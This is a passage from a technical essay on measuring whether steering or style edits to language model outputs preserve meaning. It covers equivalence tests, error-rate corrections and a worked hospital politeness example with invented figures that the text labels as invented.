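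In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two sentences were in meaning. They used 1,000 pairs of each kind. Sentences rewritten from one level of formality to another averaged 3.83, higher than any set of ordinary paraphrases. Reviews rewritten with the opposite sentiment averaged 2.68, not far above the 2.14 for unrelated reviews. The average BERTScore was 0.92 for both kinds of rewrite.

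The researchers conclude that people perceive sentiment as part of the meaning and that treating it as a style is a mistake. On this view, a sentiment edit can't preserve meaning, because "The soup was excellent" contradicts "The soup was awful". Studies of an older kind of rewriting system raise a more general doubt. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, they found that style and content didn't separate inside the model.

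Mir and colleagues and Pauli and colleagues instead define content as everything outside the requested change. A restaurant review rewritten from negative to positive preserves its content if it still describes the same restaurant, but not if the restaurant's name changes. Pauli and colleagues told their annotators to count lost, invented or distorted facts as errors "except where necessary to achieve the requested change".

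Under both views, the edit changed the opinion in the review but kept the same restaurant. The views differ over whether to call this preserving the meaning. Ordinary usage favours Yamshchikov and colleagues, since nobody would say that turning their complaint into a compliment preserved its meaning. But the other definition is more useful for testing, because it focuses the test on the details that should have survived. A report can satisfy both by stating that the edit reversed the opinion and kept the restaurant, the dishes and the prices.

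However, the word "necessary" should be read strictly. One source sentence in the test set is a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch. In the positive rewrite that is meant to be faithful, they "strengthen important ties" over lunch, which adds a claim about diplomacy that a positive tone didn't require. The deliberately damaged rewrite of the same headline is positive just by saying that the Chinese president "enjoys" the lunches.

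On a strict reading, the "should" in V2 is damage, because V1 is polite and still says that the nurse is required to stop the infusion, so being polite doesn't require weakening the obligation. An and colleagues' judging instructions count "must" as a sign of impoliteness, so under them "should" would be part of the requested change. Raters' low agreement on politeness in the new test set may mean that they also found it hard to tell the requested change from damage, although the choice of sentences could have caused it too.

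Similarly, a text can often be made to sound more certain without changing its claims. Suppose an edit is meant to make a doctor's letters sound more confident, and the source reads "I just wanted to mention that this drug may cause drowsiness." Cutting the first six words makes the sentence more confident and preserves the medical claim, whereas replacing "may cause" with "causes" changes it.

Sometimes no faithful rewrite exists. "The soup was cold and we waited an hour" can hardly become a positive review unless the writer drops or changes the facts. If those facts must stay, the edit should fail on this sentence, and a tester should record that the request was impossible instead of relaxing the standard.

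Imitating a particular author is harder still, because nobody has specified what the requested change includes. Tran and colleagues' survey lists narrative perspective as part of style, but changing "I saw the nurse stop the infusion" to "The nurse stopped the infusion" loses the fact that the speaker saw it happen. A judge may also fail to recognise the style reliably. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models a sample of an author's writing and asked them which of two texts had been generated using another sample from that author. The best judge overall, gpt-4.1, was right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

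Jangra and colleagues consider content preservation well studied and no longer the main challenge in this kind of writing. That is plausible for open-ended emails and stories, which a model writes from a short request. It is less reassuring for rewriting, where the source determines every detail. Tran and colleagues' own examples showed that steering can still lose some of those details.

### A written list of permitted changes

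Testers can settle most of these cases by writing down, before they see any outputs, what the edit may change. For the ward's politeness edit, the list could look like this:

| Part of the text | May change | Has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | greetings, thanks, "please", "kindly" | nothing |
| Wording | word order, synonyms that the ward treats as equal | terms that the ward distinguishes |
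| Obligation | the expression, such as "must" or "is required to" | whether the action is required, recommended, allowed or forbidden |
| Certainty | phrases like "I just wanted to mention" | "may", "usually" and similar words in claims about patients or drugs |
| Numbers and conditions | the format, such as "90" or "ninety" | values, units, limits and exceptions |
| Duties | nothing | who does what, with no duty added or missing |

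V1 passes if the ward uses "drip" and "infusion" for the same thing. V2 fails on obligation, V3 and V5 on numbers and conditions, and V4 and V6 on duties. The list can also be used to judge outputs other than these six. "Thank you for your care. The nurse must stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 90" passes because thanks are allowed. "The nurse must, where possible, stop the infusion" fails because it adds an exception. "Would you kindly stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 90?" fails because a reader can't tell whether stopping is required.

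Some changes won't fit any entry on the list. Testers can count these as damage until the person responsible for the text decides, then add the decision to the list and apply it to the outputs they have already judged. Before the main test, two people should apply the list separately to a few dozen pairs and reword the entries on which they disagree. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that they will disagree on several.

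The list is specific to one edit and one use of it. In a personal email, "You must come to lunch" is a warm invitation, and "It would be lovely if you could come to lunch" is a faithful rewrite. The ward's list would flag that rewrite for weakening an obligation, but a list for personal emails should allow it.

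## From individual pairs to a verdict on the edit

A hospital that adopts a politeness edit will run it on thousands of texts, far more than anyone can read, so a tester has to estimate from a sample how often the edit damages content and then decide whether the damage is rare enough.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the edit changes nothing, which is rejected only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Small samples seldom justify rejecting it, so the easiest way to find no significant difference is to collect very few ratings.

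Xu and colleagues faced this problem in their study of biased judges, where they needed to show that making answers wordier or terser hadn't made them better or worse. For 250 pairs, three people compared the reworded answer with the original on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 (equal) to 5 (much better). The average rating for overall quality was 2.94 (standard deviation 0.55), which was not significantly different from 3 (p = 0.086). But with only 10 pairs and the same spread, even an average of 2.65 would not have differed significantly from 3.

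They therefore added an equivalence test. They fixed an equivalence margin of 0.30 in advance, so that any average between 2.70 and 3.30 would count as no difference, and ran two one-sided tests:

- The first tests whether the data rule out a true average of 2.70 or lower.
- The second tests whether they rule out a true average of 3.30 or higher.

If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the answers count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from about 2.88 to 3.00, so the rewording passes. With 10 pairs and the same average, it would run from 2.62 to 3.26 and the rewording would fail, because with this method a small sample makes equivalence harder to show.

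The result depends on the margin, so testers have to choose it before they see the data. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzles, but on a hospital ward an edit could damage up to one more instruction in every ten and still pass.

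Many claims of equivalence have no margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights in less memory, performs as well as the original, and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

An equivalence test is also only as good as its measurements. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, made inconsistent documents by combining passages from different translation systems. Professional translators scored these and ordinary translations with Error Span Annotation. The mixed documents averaged 86.9 and the ordinary ones 86.1, which made them equivalent within the 3-point margin. But when readers were asked which of two passages came from one consistent translator, they chose the ordinary one in 87.3% of trials, so the scores didn't reflect a fault that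 readers could perceive. A tester should therefore show that a check responds to known damage before using it to claim that an edit does none.

### Rare errors behind a good average

An edit can pass an equivalence test on the average rating even if it ruins a few texts. Suppose raters give 98 of 100 rewritten ward instructions a 3, and give the other two a 1 because the rewrites reverse the action. The average is 2.96, well within Xu and colleagues' margin. In their data, factual consistency averaged 3.01, but 2.4% of the ratings, or 18 of 750, marked the reworded answer as worse. Those ratings could come from six answers that all three raters marked as worse, or from 18 answers that only one rater did.

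Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, repeating the comparison with five samples of the data used for compression. Accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, although 9.1% of answers were right with the first method and wrong with the second, and the reverse was true of 8.5%. In published results, he found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models answered different questions correctly.

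A tester who cares about rare errors should count damaged pairs instead. Suppose 300 randomly chosen pairs contain none. If the true damage rate is r, the chance of this result is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without damage. Even a 1% rate would mean 50 damaged texts among 5,000.

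The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. Ten outputs for each of 30 prompts would be weaker evidence than one output for each of 300 prompts, because outputs for the same prompt tend to fail together.

It also assumes that the check would have found any damage present. The limit rises to about 1.25% if the check's sensitivity is 0.80, and to about 5% if it is 0.20. A sensitivity of 0.20 is realistic for some judges. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring a transaction agent found only about a fifth of the known types of problem, and flagged nothing in one test.

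### Correcting the flag rate

Most checks also flag some sound pairs, so the share of flagged pairs isn't the share of damaged ones. If r is the true damage rate, the share of pairs flagged is

p = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers damaged pairs that the check catches, and the second covers false alarms. Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

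r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a check with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 9% of pairs. The estimate is

r = (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.75 ≈ 5.3%

Among 1,000 pairs, about 53 would be damaged. The check would flag 43 of those and also 47 of the 947 sound pairs, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

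The estimate can be much less certain than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the tester measured sensitivity on 100 damaged pairs and specificity on 100 sound ones, then flagged 90 of 1,000 new pairs, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 10.5%. With 1,000 sound pairs, it narrows to between 2.5% and 8.5%. When damage is rare, a small error in the specificity considerably changes the number of false alarms, so most of the labelling effort should go into sound pairs.

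If the tester generated several outputs per prompt, the interval should allow for that too. The tester can do this by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random instead of single pairs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) drew whole papers in this way when it corrected a model's verdicts on whether comments from different reviewers were similar.

The correction fails if the error rates were measured on a different kind of text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a useless one. When a Gemma judge marked biology answers, J was 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it produced a confident estimate that the worse model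 was better.

Testers can easily make the same mistake when comparing edited and unedited outputs. Suppose 3% of each are damaged and the check has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both, but the polite wording of the edited outputs lowers its specificity from 0.98 to 0.93. The check flags 4.3% of the unedited outputs and 9.2% of the edited ones. If the tester corrects both figures with the specificity for unedited text, the estimated damage rate is 3% without the edit and 9.2% with it. The edit then seems to triple the damage rate, although it has added no damage. Testers should therefore measure the check's error rates separately on edited and unedited outputs.

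### Comparing answers in open generation

When the model generates open-ended answers, the tester can compare the range of answers before and after the edit. Suppose a nurse asks, "The pressure is 85. What should I do about the infusion?" The model answers 20 times without the edit and 20 times with it, and the tester groups the 40 answers by meaning, for instance by mutual entailment.

| Answer | Without the edit | With the edit |
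|---|---|---|
| Stop the infusion | 14 | 9 |
| Slow it down | 4 | 4 |
| Use your own judgement | 2 | 7 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

½ × (|14 − 9| + |4 − 4| + |2 − 7|) / 20 = 0.25

The distance is 0 if each kind of answer has the same share in both sets, and 1 if the sets have no kind of answer in common. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this distance in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* to check whether training a model to hedge had also changed its answers. They had a language model group the answers and told it to ignore expressions of uncertainty, which the training was meant to add. For a politeness edit, the grouping should ignore differences in courtesy but not in obligation.

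Two sets of 20 answers will usually differ even if nothing has changed. Eikema and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between two sets from the original model. A permutation test estimates the effect of chance without generating more text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply such a test to similarity scores, but it works equally well with groups of answers:

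1. Calculate the observed distance, here 0.25.
2. Pool the 40 answers, keeping the group each belongs to.
3. Divide them at random into two sets of 20 and calculate the distance again.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the distance is at least 0.25.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of repeats).

Dividing these answers at random gives an average distance of about 0.17, and a distance of 0.25 or more about 28% of the time, so the shift towards "use your own judgement" could easily be chance. But this doesn't show that the edit is harmless, because 20 answers are too few to detect a moderate shift. With 100 answers in each set and the same shares, a distance of 0.25 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 divisions.

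In practice, a tester would use many questions and compare the average distance between edited and unedited sets with the average distance between two unedited sets. To claim equivalence, the tester also needs to set a margin for how far the first average may exceed the second. If the first is clearly larger, somebody has to read the answers in the groups that grew, because a different answer isn't necessarily wrong, as Ilia and Aziz pointed out. In this example, though, some nurses would be told that stopping the infusion is up to them.

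### Choosing the steering strength on separate prompts

There is no standard way to choose the steering strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice largely heuristic. Experimenters try several strengths and keep the one with the best results. The damage rate measured for that strength will usually be lower than its true rate, because chance errors that make a strength look better also make it more likely to be chosen.

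Suppose an edit damages 5% of outputs at each of five strengths, and the tester tries each strength on a different set of 100 prompts. The lowest of the five observed rates will average about 2.6%, roughly half the true rate. Using the same prompts for all five strengths makes their results tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this underestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

The remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, split its questions in half for this reason and kept both versions of each question in the same half. For the ward, all instructions from one protocol should likewise go in the same set, since they share wording.

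Choosing an edit's strength on separate prompts doesn't help if the selection rule leaves out meaning. *LocUS* (2026) also uses separate data, and accepts a strength only if perplexity on Wikipedia text at most doubles and the MMLU score stays above 99% of its original value. An edit could meet both conditions while changing every "must" to "should".

### The full procedure

The checks from the earlier sections fit into the following order:

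1. **Name what must stay fixed.** Write the list of permitted changes, the increase in politeness the edit has to achieve, and the largest acceptable increase in damage.
2. **Collect and divide the prompts.** They should resemble the texts the edit will be used on. Keep one part for choosing the strength and another for the final test.
3. **Add controls.** For every prompt, generate the unedited output and outputs under edits of the same size in a few random directions.
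4. **Plant known errors.** Add small meaning changes to sound rewrites, and measure each check's sensitivity to each type. Measure specificity on the undamaged rewrites.
5. **Combine checks whose errors differ.** Measure the combination on the same planted errors.
6. **Send disagreements to people.** They should also read a random sample of the outputs that every check passed.
7. **Repeat across steering strengths** on the first set of prompts, and choose one.
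8. **Test the chosen strength once** on the second set.

The unedited outputs are the baseline, and the random directions show whether any disturbance of that size would do the same harm. Ong and colleagues found that random directions barely changed a model's behaviour, but that may not hold for another model or a stronger edit.

Whether a test finds anything can depend on the prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used language models to propose differences between an original and an altered model, then tested each proposal on new prompts. They first tried this on models with known personas and found the persona in every run. They then audited a model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed none of 135 proposed differences when the prompts were about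 personality and values, but about 10 of 50 when the prompts asked the model to complete a text, often about a person. They warn that their method can miss rare failures, which is another reason to count damaged pairs directly.

### The politeness edit from start to finish

The following invented results show how the steps work together. The hospital decides that the edit must make instructions clearly more polite and may raise the damage rate by at most one percentage point. The tester collects 900 instructions, 300 for choosing the strength and 600 for the final test.

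The tester plants 50 errors of each type and runs three checks. One compares numbers, one tests entailment in both directions, and one classifies each text as requiring the action or only recommending it.

| Planted error | Numbers | Entailment | Obligation question | At least one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 0 | 20 | 43 | 45 |
| Changed number | 50 | 31 | 2 | 50 |
| Reversed action | 0 | 46 | 5 | 47 |
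| Missing condition | 38 | 35 | 3 | 46 |
| Added duty | 1 | 37 | 4 | 38 |
| False alarms in 200 sound rewrites | 2 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

No single check is good enough, but together they catch at least 90% of each type of meaning change except added duties. Combining them lowers specificity to 0.90. A second entailment model might have added little, because it would probably miss many of the same weakened obligations as the first.

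Next, the tester tries four steering strengths on the 300 tuning instructions. People confirm or reject the flags and rate politeness from 1 to 5.

| Steering strength α | Average politeness | Damaged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 5 (1.7%) |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 8 (2.7%) |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 8 (2.7%) |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 31 (10.3%) |

A strength of 0.4 is the better choice, since 0.6 adds almost no politeness but causes nearly four times as much damage. The tester then runs the edit at 0.4 on the 600 new instructions. The checks flag 82 edited outputs, and people confirm that 24 of them are damaged.

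| Confirmed damage in 600 outputs | Unedited | Random directions (average) | Politeness edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Changed number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversed action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing condition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Added duty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 (1.5%) | 10 (1.7%) | 24 (4.0%) |

The edit damages 4.0% of the new instructions and 2.7% of the ones used for tuning. All of the increase over the unedited outputs comes from weakened obligations. Random directions add hardly any weakened obligations, so the politeness direction probably causes them.

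The increase in damage is 2.5 percentage points. Suppose 21 instructions came out damaged only with the edit, 6 only without it and 3 both times. The 90% confidence interval for the increase then runs from 1.1 to 3.9 points. All of it lies above the hospital's limit of one point, so the edit fails. (The hospital only minds an increase in damage, so it needs just one of the two one-sided tests.)

People also read 300 of the 518 edited outputs that no check had flagged and found no damage. By the earlier calculation, at most about 1% of the 518 are damaged, or about five more texts.

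A sample of 600 was enough to reject this edit, but it would have been too small to approve a good one. Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference:

n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of prompts on which the two outputs get different verdicts, and m is the margin. In this test d is 27/600, or 4.5%, so a margin of one point requires about 2,800 instructions. A margin of two points would require about 700.

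The tester could build a new steering vector from polite and impolite sentences that express the same obligations, and repeat the procedure. They could reuse the planted errors, but would need to measure the checks' specificity again on the new outputs. The next final test would also need new instructions, because the 600 used in the last one have influenced the design of the edit.
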